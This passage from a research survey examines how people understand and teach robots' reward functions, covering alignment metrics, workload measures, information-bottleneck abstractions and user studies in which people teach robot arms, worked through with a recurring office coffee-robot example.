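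The results supported none of her six hypotheses. The type of practice had no significant effect on the number of correct routes in the first test (p = 0.53) or on regret (p = 0.70), and the second test showed no significant difference either. The abstract nevertheless reports better retention, because the two groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right in the second test, while the control group got slightly fewer. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59), as could the difference in how regret changed (p = 0.23). Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 and perhaps 40.

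The written explanations are more direct evidence of how people learn from demonstrations. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the costs and rewards of features, such as whether fetching an object was worth the extra distance. Only two mostly imitated the demonstrations. Four mainly restated the task, three mainly wrote about how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category.

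The people who reasoned about costs did better than most of the others on both tests, in correct routes and in regret. But Narayan reports no significance test for this comparison, and the other groups had between one and four members. She also allows that people who naturally reason this way may be better at predicting routes. Some participants may also have written about costs because they had already worked them out. The study gives some support to modelling people as inferring a reward, but it can't show whether encouraging them to reason about costs would improve their predictions.

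## Which explanations do people understand, and at what cost in effort?

Someone who has learned the coffee robot's reward function may be able to describe it without being able to predict a route, or the other way round. Huang and colleagues asked people only to pick out the car's path, whereas participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* also described the agent in writing. Results from such different tests are hard to compare. The effort an explanation takes also matters, because a complete explanation doesn't help people who give up halfway through.

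### Four tests of understanding

Suppose the coffee robot's partner believes the weights are 10 for a laptop cell, 4 for a person cell and 1 for a step. Only the laptop weight is wrong, and its true value is 1.5. Sanneman and Shah's 2021 plan for comparing reward explanations included four ways to test such a partner.

In a free response, the partner describes the objective in their own words. They might write that the robot saves steps but keeps away from laptops and people. A marker checking for the three features would give this answer full marks. In feature selection, the partner picks the features that count from a list that includes irrelevant ones. They would tick steps, laptops and people, leave out the rug, and get full marks again.

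Asking the partner to choose between trajectories can reveal the mistake. They correctly choose the detour in room A, but wrongly choose it again in room B because they think the route past the laptop has a penalty of 26, when it is 9. However, a guess between two routes is right half the time, so the tester needs many pairs of routes.

In the last test, the partner gives their best demonstration by drawing the whole route the robot should take. This test is harder to pass by guessing, but a person who knows the right weights may still fail it by planning badly.

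### Scoring a ranking and a route

Sanneman and colleagues use one score for what a person believes about the features and another for the route they draw. For the ranking score, the person puts the features in order of importance. The order is then broken down into pairs, such as "person counts more than laptop", and compared with the true pairs:

ranking score = (pairs in both orders) ÷ (pairs in either order)

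The true pairs are person over laptop, person over step, and laptop over step. The partner's pairs are laptop over person, laptop over step, and person over step. Two pairs appear in both lists, and the lists contain four different pairs, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5.

The ranking score doesn't measure how much more one feature counts than another. A partner who thought the laptop weight was 3.5 would have the order right and score 1, but they would still get room B wrong, because they would calculate a penalty of 13 for the route past the laptop and 12 for the detour. The order also depends on the unit of distance, so the tester has to specify it. Distance outranks a laptop cell when measured in metres but not when measured in steps.

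The demonstration score compares the person's route with the best and worst possible routes, using the true reward function R for all three:

demonstration score = 1 − (R(best) − R(human)) ÷ (R(best) − R(worst))

In room A the partner draws the detour, which is the best route, and scores 1. In room B they draw the detour again, but it earns a total reward of −12 and the best route earns −9. The number of steps must be limited, because otherwise the robot could wander forever and there would be no worst route. If the worst route within the limit earns −21, the partner's route is 3 below the best and the worst is 12 below it, so the partner scores 1 − 3/12 = 0.75.

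A looser limit would give the same mistake a higher score. If the worst route earned −49, the partner would score 0.925. If they could choose only between the two routes, the detour would be the worst route and they would score 0. Demonstration scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare.

### Feature alignment and policy alignment

The partner scores 0.5 for the ranking and 1 for the route in room A, and both scores are correct. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined whether measures like these reflect one kind of understanding or several. They tested four measures on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding how few underlying quantities could account for the way scores rise and fall together.

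In her thesis, Sanneman reports two measures of alignment. Feature alignment is how closely two parties agree on the features and weights of a reward. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviours they derive from their rewards match. Both can measure how well a person understands a robot's reward or how well a robot has learned what a person wants. Neither requires anyone to write down the person's true reward function.

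The behaviour-based measures had weaker factor loadings, meaning they tracked their underlying quantity less closely. Sanneman and colleagues think this is because people also have to turn the reward function into a route. Using both kinds of test can help distinguish misunderstanding the reward function from difficulty planning a route. A partner who ranks the features correctly but draws a poor route probably needs to see the robot's own route rather than hear the weights again.

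Researchers who test robots that learn people's reward functions have a similar choice of measures. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe a user who cares equally about a short path and a smooth ride, with a weight of 0.5 on each. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and a second has 0.6 and 0.4, so both are equally close to the true weights. On one driving task, the first estimate lost 0.08 in reward and the second lost 0.52. With a different destination, the first lost 0.17 and the second lost nothing.

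They prove that, unless the estimated weights are identical to the true ones, there is no limit on how much reward the resulting behaviour may lose, however close the weights are. Nearly perfect behaviour on one task also doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour on the next.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also simulated three robot problems, including one with a robot arm serving drinks. The correlation between how close the estimated weights were to the true ones and how much reward the robot earned averaged only 0.41 to 0.45, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation between reward on one task and reward on another averaged 0.44 and 0.48 in two of the problems and 0.80 in the drinks problem. They drew the estimates at random, so these figures don't show how often a human partner would have the same problem, but they are a good reason not to judge a partner's understanding by one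 task or one list of weights.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer measure that doesn't use weights. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of possible behaviour with the reward function's ranking. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient, so the shaped reward for room A, with its single penalty at the fork, would get the same result as the original weights, although nobody could tell from it that the laptop matters. The coefficient can help a designer check whether a reward function ranks behaviour correctly, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the function.

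### Measuring effort

Sanneman and colleagues define workload as the relationship between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. The same list of eight weights can therefore impose a heavier workload on someone reading it while steering a trolley than on someone reading it at a desk.

Most researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in after finishing a task (*Synthetic TLX*, 2026), rating mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weighted the six ratings, but some researchers average them without weights, as in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), which uses a 21-point scale.

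Averaging the six workload answers can hide the effort of reading an explanation. If a longer list of weights raises a partner's mental demand rating by 6 points and leaves the other five answers alone, the average rises by only 1. Sanneman and colleagues describe other ways to measure workload. Researchers can give people a second task and see how much their performance suffers, or record heart rate, skin responses and eye movements. The physical measurements are more intrusive and hard to take outside a laboratory.

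Most tests of understanding also come after an explanation, when people can concentrate fully. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which comes from aviation research, people answer questions at various points while they work. The questions cover whether they have noticed what is around them, understand it, and can predict what will happen next. Sanneman and colleagues suggest adding measures of reward understanding to this kind of test. For example, the partner might have to rank the robot's reward weights halfway through a busy shift, which would be closer to the conditions in which they would use that knowledge.

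Sanneman and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced workload by giving people information they needed, others in which the extra information increased it, and others that found little effect. The effect depends largely on what the person would otherwise have had to work out.

### Comparing the kinds of explanation

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah gave people different types of information about reward functions with different numbers of features. Stating the reward information directly worked well whether there were few features or many, but workload was higher when people received all or nearly all of it.

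Abstractions supported understanding better than any approach except direct information. When the reward function was complex, they were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants. This would favour giving the office robot's partner the list of eight weights if they have time to study it, and a few well-chosen groups if they don't.

These results only partly match Sanneman and Shah's 2021 prediction that feature-space explanations would work best with a few readable features. Direct information remained effective as the number of features grew.

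That doesn't settle what happens when the features are obscure. People can read a list of 20 familiar objects, but even three features from a neural network may mean nothing to them. The choice of test may also affect the results. In a ranking test, someone who has just read a list of weights can copy the order, while someone who has watched a few routes has to infer it. A test that asks for a route is fairer to the second person.

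Sanneman's thesis adds two further kinds of complexity: how many tasks a person has to do while receiving the explanation, and how many agents share the work. Together, her experiments again suggest a trade-off, in which direct and complete information about the reward raises people's workload. Well-chosen abstractions were again a promising compromise.

People rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than a few agents with complicated plans. An office might then do better with one robot for coffee and another for post than with one robot that combines both rounds. But these were people's own ratings, and in earlier experiments such ratings often did not match how well people could predict an agent.

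Showing people more types of explanation can also demand more effort from them than it is worth. In the journal version of their study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues describe combining saliency maps with reward bars as imposing a disproportionately high cognitive load.

### Finding groups with the information bottleneck

If abstractions are a good compromise, someone has to choose the groups. The information bottleneck is a mathematical method for doing this. It replaces a detailed description X with a shorter one, Z, while trying to keep what matters for predicting some quantity Y. For a reward explanation, X is the features, Y is the reward, and Z is the group a feature belongs to. Sanneman and colleagues write the aim as:

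maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

Informativeness, I(Y; Z), is the amount of information the groups carry about the reward. Complexity, I(X; Z), is the amount they carry about the original features. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. β sets how much informativeness each additional bit of complexity must add to be worth including. Raising β leads to fewer, broader groups.

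Sanneman and colleagues measure the quality of a grouping by its distortion, which is the average squared difference between the true reward and the best guess from the group alone. Unlike informativeness, distortion accounts for the size of an error. Mistaking a penalty of 1.5 for one of 2 does little harm, while mistaking it for one of 4 could mislead the partner.

The office robot shows how much the choice of groups can matter. Apart from steps, its seven features came up 50 times in ten trips. As before, the best guess for each group is its average penalty.

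| Grouping of the seven features | Complexity in bits | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one group | 0 | 1.64 |
| Electronics; living things; floor hazards | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| People and cables; laptops, dogs and door sills; rugs and printers | 1.54 | 0.05 |
| All seven separate | 2.31 | 0 |

The two middle groupings have almost the same complexity, but the one that puts similar penalties together has about an eighth of the other's distortion. The information bottleneck favours that kind of grouping and requires only the possible inputs, how often each comes up, and the reward for each.

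Some evidence suggests that people find such compressed descriptions natural. Sanneman and colleagues cite research finding that colour words, words for family members and pronouns in many languages come close to the best possible balance between precision and complexity. For example, "crimson" describes a colour more precisely than "red", but using such specific words requires a larger vocabulary.

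However, complexity in bits doesn't measure how hard it is to memorise groups that have no common name. The two groupings differ by only 0.02 bits, but most people would probably find the one with lower distortion harder to use from memory.

### Testing the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah tested the theory in two online experiments. They expected people to understand a reward function less well when its explanation was more distorted, and to report a higher workload when the explanation was more complex.

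In one experiment, people had to cross a grid of 25 squares by a shortest route, collecting as much reward as possible. Each square was worth between −1 and +1. In the "Manhattan" grid, the best square was worth +1, and the value fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to −1. In the "random" grid, the squares had unrelated values. Participants saw a coloured map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and gave a value for each.

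The other experiment used 122 colours. In one version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it. In the other, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight bands and gave neighbouring bands very different rewards. For example, a blue value of 0.124 earned 0.5, while 0.126 earned −0.5. Participants saw a map of the colour chart with its regions and values, then chose a route through a separate grid of coloured samples.

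Good groupings normally have less distortion the more complex they are, which would make it hard to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. To get complex explanations that were still bad, Sanneman and colleagues also generated groupings for the wrong purpose. In the grid, some divided the squares by column, and in the colour task, some divided the colours by how red they were. They report that adding more of these red-based groups made almost no difference to how well one could predict the blue reward.

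Fifty-one people completed the grid experiment and 47 the colour experiment. The researchers excluded those who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers, leaving 45 in each. Everyone saw one explanation for each of two reward functions. After each explanation, they ranked squares or colours by importance, drew their best route and answered the NASA-TLX questions.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

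| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and demonstration score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | weak (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, uneven reward | −0.40 | weak (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

The other correlations are all significant at p < 0.001. The correlation between distortion and the ranking score appears in every task, but the other two are less robust. When each task is analyzed separately, complexity and workload are significantly correlated only in the random grid.

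The link between complexity and workload becomes clearer when Sanneman and colleagues combine the two reward functions within each experiment and account for some people always reporting more effort than others. In the grid experiment, workload then rose by 33.5 points for each extra bit of complexity, from about 80 for an explanation with no information. In the colour experiment, it rose by 39.4 points per bit, from 156. Both trends were significant.

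The higher starting value in the colour experiment suggests the task was harder to begin with. People had to find each sample's colour on the chart, see which region it was in, look up the value, and plan a route in another grid. In the grid experiment, the map showed the values in the squares they had to cross. The two experiments used different participants and tasks, though, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the display.

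The route scores are consistent with the same interpretation. For an explanation with no distortion, the fitted ranking scores were almost the same in both experiments, at 0.35 for the grids and 0.34 for the colours. The fitted demonstration score was 1.02 for the grids, slightly above the maximum because it comes from a straight-line fit, but only 0.73 for the colours. People seem to have ranked the features about equally well in both experiments but to have had more trouble turning the colour values into a route. Sanneman and colleagues also point out that some people with useless colour maps guessed the best route, which would further weaken the link between distortion and route scores.

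### How much the ranking scores reveal

The correlation of −0.97 in the Manhattan grid may overstate how much lower distortion improves understanding, because the map was still on the screen when people ranked the squares. They could read off the answer without remembering or inferring anything.

Even a person who reads an abstraction perfectly can score only as well as the abstraction allows. If the whole grid is one region, they will sensibly answer that all squares are equally important, which misses every true difference between them. In the office robot example, a partner who fully believed the grouping into electronics, living things and floor hazards would get a ranking score of 0.44 across all eight features, compared with 0.81 for the grouping by similar penalties. These figures leave out pairs that a ranking treats as equal. The partner understands the explanation equally well in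 both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from what the explanation contains.

People scored only about 0.35 even when the explanation had no distortion, which is also odd because a perfect ranking scores 1. Someone who put 25 squares of differing importance in a random order, with no ties, would average about a third. The word "important" may partly explain the low scores. The ranking score uses the size of a weight regardless of its sign, so a square worth −1 is as important as one worth +1. In the survey's example, someone who read every value correctly but ranked the squares from most to least rewarding would score only about 0.25. Participants saw worked examples beforehand, but they could easily have missed this distinction.

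The ranking results are therefore better evidence that distortion limits learning than that people learned a great deal. The demonstration scores for the grids are more persuasive evidence of learning, because people had to use the values to plan. With a good map, they chose routes close to the best, and they did worse as distortion rose.

Sanneman and colleagues found some evidence that abstraction works better for smooth reward functions, since the ranking correlations were stronger for the Manhattan grid and the smooth colour reward. Neighbouring squares in the Manhattan grid have similar values, so a region on the map is a natural unit. If so, abstraction would suit the office robot's reward less well, because laptops and printers are both electronics but a laptop cell has three times the penalty of a printer cell.

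### From a coloured grid to an office

All these tasks are small, and participants had no time limit. They spent about 20 minutes on the grid survey and 28 on the colour survey, with nothing else to do, whereas people working alongside a robot may have to read an explanation between other jobs. Differences in effort can also be hard to detect when effort is low to begin with, which Merker and colleagues suggest as a reason they found no clear effect on workload when people taught a robot.

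A grid of 25 squares also has only 70 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, and the researchers checked in pilot studies that people could solve the tasks. So planning was less likely to hinder people than it would be on a real office floor. An explanation that works well in the grid might still leave the partner with too much arithmetic in the office.

Workload may not always rise linearly with an explanation's complexity. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that removing too much detail can make an explanation harder to interpret, which would increase the effort. A partner who hears only that the robot "avoids obstacles" has little to remember, but may have to work out whether a rug counts as one. The researchers also started from the true reward function and used an exact version of the information bottleneck, which becomes slow as the number of inputs grows. They leave confirming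 the results in other settings to future work.

If the relationships do hold elsewhere, a designer could set a limit on workload and use it to work out how complex an explanation can be. In the grid experiment, a limit of 130 points would allow about 1.5 bits of complexity, and the designer would then look for the grouping with the least distortion at that level. The figure of 130 describes an average participant in that experiment, so it can't be applied to the office robot. A designer would first have to measure how much effort the robot's own explanations take, preferably for different people.

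It may also be possible to give people more useful information while lowering their workload. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to choose between reward functions. When participants could also see the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, their workload was lower by a factor of 1.5 than with the reward functions alone, and their success in picking functions that produced good behaviour rose by 41%. The coefficient spared them some of the work of deducing behaviour from a formula, but the group was small and made up of experts.

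Sanneman and colleagues warn that designers may have reasons to choose detailed explanations that users find too demanding. They suggest that users could set the balance between detail and effort themselves. A new colleague might then ask the office robot for all eight weights on a quiet afternoon, but for only three or four groups during the morning rush.

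## Does explaining the reward help a person teach the agent?

In most experiments so far, the robot had a fixed reward function and a person had to learn it. When only the human knows the true reward, the robot has to learn it, and a reward explanation describes the robot's current estimate, which may be wrong. In Sanneman's transparent value alignment, the robot explains its estimate to the human because the best next lesson depends on what the robot has got wrong, which is hard to infer from its behaviour.

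### Choosing the next lesson

Suppose the coffee robot's partner has a new laptop, and their preferences amount to a penalty of 5 for each cell beside it. They couldn't state that number, but they know which route they would take in any room. They agree with the penalties of 1 for each step and 4 for each cell beside a person. Another room, room D, has the usual short route and a detour of 18 steps.

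| Laptop weight | Room A (8-step detour) | Room B (12-step detour) | Room D (18-step detour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (what the partner wants) | Detour | Detour | Past the laptop |
| 1.5 (one possible estimate) | Detour | Past the laptop | Past the laptop |
| 10 (another possible estimate) | Detour | Detour | Detour |

If the robot's estimate is 1.5, the partner should demonstrate the detour in room B, which shows that the weight is at least 3. If the estimate is 10, that demonstration teaches the robot nothing, because it would have taken the detour anyway. The partner should instead carry the coffee past the laptop in room D, which shows that the weight is at most 6. In room A the robot takes the detour with either estimate, so a partner who has watched it only there can't tell which demonstration to give.

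They could show that the weight is between 3 and 6 by demonstrating in both rooms, without knowing the robot's estimate. The report therefore saves only one demonstration when one weight is uncertain. It would save many more for the office robot, because most of its eight weights may already be right.

The paperclip game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the same feature. The person gave up 0.04 by making one paperclip and one staple, because a robot that knew nothing of their preferences would have misread a choice to make two paperclips. Suppose the robot already knew that a paperclip was worth between 0.45 and 0.55 to them. Ninety paperclips would then be worth at most 49.5, so the robot would make 50 of each whatever the person did first. The person could make two paperclips without giving up the 0.04.

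Researchers call teaching pedagogic when the person chooses an action partly for what the learner will conclude from it. The robot, in turn, has to interpret the action as one that a helpful teacher preferred to the alternatives. Li, Shi and colleagues write in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers often use cooperative games of this kind to model value alignment.

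If the robot reports a laptop weight of 1.5 and the partner knows the right number, they can just tell the robot and don't need to demonstrate anything. But the partner here can't name the right weight, 5, just as Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down their own weights for driving. Even so, if the partner hears that the robot would pass one laptop cell to save two steps, they will know that this is too careless and that they should demonstrate a longer detour.

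### Reporting an estimate during a game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, tested this exchange in a computer game. A human commander and three robot scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 400 tiles. They also had four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. Only the commander knew how much each goal counted, as percentages that added up to 100. Of the seven sets of percentages used, four had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except collecting resources.

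In each round, every robot scout proposed a move and explained it, and the commander accepted or rejected each proposal. This gave the commander eight possible combinations of answers per round, and a typical game had about 18 rounds. The scouts could propose only once per round. Otherwise they could have kept proposing moves until the commander agreed, which would in effect have let the commander steer them.

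The software used each reply to infer the commander's priorities in two ways. It treated accepted proposals as more likely than rejected ones to fit those priorities. It also treated the commander as a teacher, who was more likely to choose a reply if it would bring the robots' estimate of the priorities closer to the truth than the other replies would. The explanations showed the robots' current estimate and justified the proposed moves. To keep them short, the software left out repetition and chose what to include based partly on how satisfied the commander had been with earlier explanations.

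The robots' estimate matched the commander's priorities as early as a quarter of the way through the game, according to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an account from BIGAI, the Beijing institute where some of the researchers work. People did not accurately understand that estimate until about halfway through.

So the robots could learn before their teachers had an accurate picture of what the robots had learned, which counts against the idea that good teaching requires one. But the commander had an easier job than someone giving demonstrations. The robots chose what to ask about, and a person can reject a bad proposal without knowing what the robots believe. The coffee robot's partner has to choose the room and the route, and needs to know the robot's estimate to do so.

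Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three types of explanation. Some types improved how people interacted with the robots without necessarily making people think the robots were inferring their priorities better. A teacher's opinion of an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps them teach.

### Indifference or inattention

When a person's distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations, the robot can't tell indifference from inattention. In their study of May 2026, Merker and colleagues write this ambiguity into the noisy choice model by giving each feature i its own number βᵢ for how much care the person takes over it:

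P(route | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(route))

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the route and wᵢ is its weight. The care and the weight appear only as a product, so a laptop weight of 5 with a care of 0.1 gives the same probabilities as a weight of 0.5 with a care of 1. If the care is zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

The robot uses how widely each feature varies to calculate the probability of every possible set of neglected features, then picks the most likely set. Four features give 16 sets, and each extra feature doubles the number, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features in the chosen set and asks for new demonstrations.

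The robot also changes how it learns by weighting each demonstration differently for different features, whereas an ordinary algorithm would pool the old and new demonstrations and treat them alike. The old demonstrations count for little on the neglected features and for a lot on the others, while the new ones count mainly on the features the robot named. If the partner concentrates on the laptop and lets the cup tilt, the robot won't conclude that spilling is acceptable.

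In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup over a table and learned from ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. With up to five further demonstrations, the method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features, and nearly as well as a version that was given the neglected features in advance. The gain was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that were good on the other three features happened to be good on height too. The simulated demonstrators attended to exactly the features the robot named, as the learning rule assumes.

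### Teaching a real arm

Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants with moderate experience with robots to teach a real robot arm by guiding it with their hands. The participants knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people, and the researchers reminded them of this before each part of the study.

Every participant taught the robot under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried out a movement based on the reward it had learned so far. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that. Each condition had two tasks, with three demonstrations per task. The robot had learned too little about distance from people in one task and too little about the laptop in the other.

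The researchers added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved. They used the robot's new reward to pick the best movements from a test set, then scored those movements by the true reward, scaled to the range of scores in that set. The score rose by 0.021 after an explanation but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. The explanation condition differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.001), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.966).

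The rollout condition supports the claim that people can't easily tell from behaviour what a learner has got wrong. After watching the robot move, participants frequently misidentified the feature it needed to learn about. After an explanation, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right one. But the researchers had arranged for the robot to name the correct feature every time. A robot that had to diagnose its own errors would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

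### The explanation and the learning rule

The gain of 0.021 came from combining the explanation with the special learning rule. When the researchers applied the ordinary rule to the same demonstrations, the score fell by 0.017, almost exactly as much as it did without guidance. So the change of rule accounts for 0.038 of the 0.039 difference between the explanation and unguided conditions.

They also applied the special rule to all three conditions. The differences between conditions were then no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the explanation condition still tended to do best. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

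The explanation still has a purpose under this interpretation. The special rule assumes that the person was concentrating on a particular feature, and the robot has good grounds to assume this only if it has asked them to. Merker and colleagues therefore consider the rule legitimate only in the explanation condition. That is reasonable for the new demonstrations, but the other half of the rule, which discounts the old demonstrations on the neglected features, depends only on the robot's own diagnosis, so a robot could apply it without explaining anything. The study didn't test the two halves separately, so its results don't show how much worse a robot would do if it gave no explanation.

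People did change what they demonstrated. On average they kept the arm only slightly further from the named object than in the other conditions, but they differed much more from one another. When the named feature was distance from people, the standard deviation between participants was 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance. Merker and colleagues think the request was ambiguous. Some participants showed the robot a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could.

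Participants also became less consistent on the features that the robot hadn't named. When it asked about the laptop, how upright they held the mug varied about twice as much as it did without guidance. They were following the robot's instruction to focus on one thing, but a robot with the ordinary learning rule would infer that they cared less about spills. This may be why the explanation didn't help under that rule.

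Explanations did not significantly affect workload. The average NASA-TLX scores were 25.6 with an explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout. The physical work was the same in each case and took people about the same time. People also didn't clearly prefer explanations, with five choosing them, five choosing the rollout and two choosing no guidance. Some of those who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete movement to correct.

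### Asking people to choose instead

A person who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again when the robot asks for another attempt. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), by the same three researchers, proposes shifting more of the effort to the robot, which shows two trajectories and has the person pick the one they prefer.

To choose good questions, the robot first edits its estimate of the weights. It keeps what it learned about features that people demonstrated carefully and discards what it learned about neglected ones. If a language model classifies a feature as irrelevant, the robot assumes that the feature's weight is near zero. The paper calls this edited estimate an informed prior. The robot then asks the question that should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, which will usually involve a neglected feature. It can also name that feature and ask the person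 to focus on it when comparing the trajectories.

In two simulated tasks, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions.

Explanations did worse in the simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, a robot with the informed prior learned quickly from explained questions at first, but its reward later got worse. With the standard method, explained questions eventually led to a worse reward than unexplained ones in every setting.

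For example, suppose the coffee robot tells its partner that it is unsure about the laptop and shows them the two routes in room A. A partner who considers only the laptop will pick the detour. They will pick it again in rooms B and D, and would do so even if the detour took a hundred steps. The robot learns that cells beside a laptop are bad, but it can't learn how many steps it should take to avoid one.

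Twelve people then answered questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Each person used all four combinations of informed or uninformed questions, with or without an explanation, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Informed questions and explanations each improved the learned reward significantly (p < 0.001 for both). Either one alone was better than neither, with no significant difference between the two (p = 0.976), and the combination did best.

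These people benefited from explanations, although explanations had eventually hindered the robot in simulations. One likely reason is that the simulated person weighed all the features correctly even without an explanation, while real people have trouble comparing two moving arms on four features at once. The user study also stopped at ten questions, so we don't know whether the benefit would have faded later.

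| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed questions | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed questions | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Uninformed questions with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed questions with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations significantly reduced workload (p = 0.002), unlike in the May study. People also found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and understood their purpose better (p = 0.026). They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113), and their preferences among the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). Better-chosen questions clearly improved what the robot learned but had no significant effect on workload or any of these ratings.

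As in the May study, it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the learning rule in the October study. In the method *Asking Smarter Questions* describes, when the robot names a feature, it treats the person's answer as depending on that feature alone. The explanation conditions therefore changed both what people read and how the software used their answers, and the researchers didn't report a comparison that varied only one of these. They also gave the software the correct list of neglected features. A simulated demonstrator supplied the initial teaching, so participants were filling gaps they hadn't left themselves.

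Some people disliked concentrating on one feature. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another liked to balance the features. If they did so when answering, the robot could have misread their answers. Suppose the coffee robot asks about the laptop and shows two six-step routes, one passing two laptop cells and the other passing three cells beside a person. If the partner's penalties are 1 per step, 5 per laptop cell and 4 per cell beside a person, the routes total 16 and 18, so they pick the route past the laptop. A robot that counts only the laptop will infer that its partner likes having coffee near the laptop.

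### Accepting or rejecting an explained reward

The robots in these two studies named a feature but didn't reveal the weight they had given it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposed a method in which the agent explains the learned reward itself and a tester accepts or rejects it.

The tester picks a situation from the training data, and the agent explains its reward there by giving the reward and the influence of each feature. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the explanation can be the list of weights. If the tester rejects the explanation, they can supply the correct influences. If that is too hard, the agent explains another reward function that fits the data, and the tester picks the explanation closer to what they want. The agent drops any reward function that conflicts with the tester's answers and repeats the process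 until its explanations pass every test.

The tester doesn't have to think of the situation where the agent would fail. In the earlier example, the tester can ask about the pedestrian walking two dogs, and the explanation will reveal a low weight on dogs even though no dog is crossing alone.

Mahmud and colleagues show that when the reward function is a weighted sum, each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible reward functions on average, so seven choices would remove 99% of them. They caution that real explanations may not be random in the way this result requires. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

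The proof also assumes that the tester and the agent measure similarity in the same way. Suppose the coffee robot asks its partner to choose between laptop weights of 1.5 and 10, with the other weights unchanged, and the partner wants 5. 1.5 is closer by subtraction. But the experiments with weighted sums used the angle between the lists of weights, which ignores their overall size. By that measure, the list with 10 is closer, with a similarity of 0.96 against 0.86. If the partner chose 1.5, the robot would rule out the weights they wanted.

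The form of the explanation also made a large difference. In the task with the dogs, the best possible average reward was −2.00. An agent that learned from ranked trajectories alone got −4.19. Adding explanations that included the sign of each weight raised this to −2.01, but adding saliency maps lowered it to −15.6, much worse than with no explanation. The maps showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them. For the coffee robot's three weights, such a map would leave up to eight combinations of plus and minus signs possible.

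Across the five simulated tasks, checking explanations improved the learned reward in most cases, while adding more ranked trajectories eventually stopped helping. But the paper reports no human participants, so it is unclear whether people could compare 64 pairs of explanations carefully, or how often they would approve a wrong one. In *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, Saisubramanian (2024) wrote that the group was still investigating how the type of feedback affects what the agent learns and how much feedback it needs.

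### Features the robot can't ask about

All these methods give the teacher a list of features, and the list may be incomplete. Mahmud and colleagues assume that the features they start with can express the intended reward. Yuan and colleagues' game had no goals beyond the four. A person at home or in an office may care about something the robot doesn't represent.

Suppose the coffee robot's partner also wants to protect a rug, which isn't among the robot's three features. They walk round it when it's in their way, so some of their routes are longer than the robot can explain. The robot might conclude that they have been careless about the number of steps and ask them to focus on that. The partner would then take the shortest route, straight across the rug, which would no longer show the robot that the rug matters, the one thing it needed to learn.

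A similar problem can arise even when the robot has the feature. The language model used by Merker and colleagues keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring it, and drops it in doubtful cases. This spares people irrelevant questions, but if somebody has an unusual concern, such as keeping hot coffee away from a bowl of fruit, the robot will treat the variation in their demonstrations as unimportant and never ask about it.

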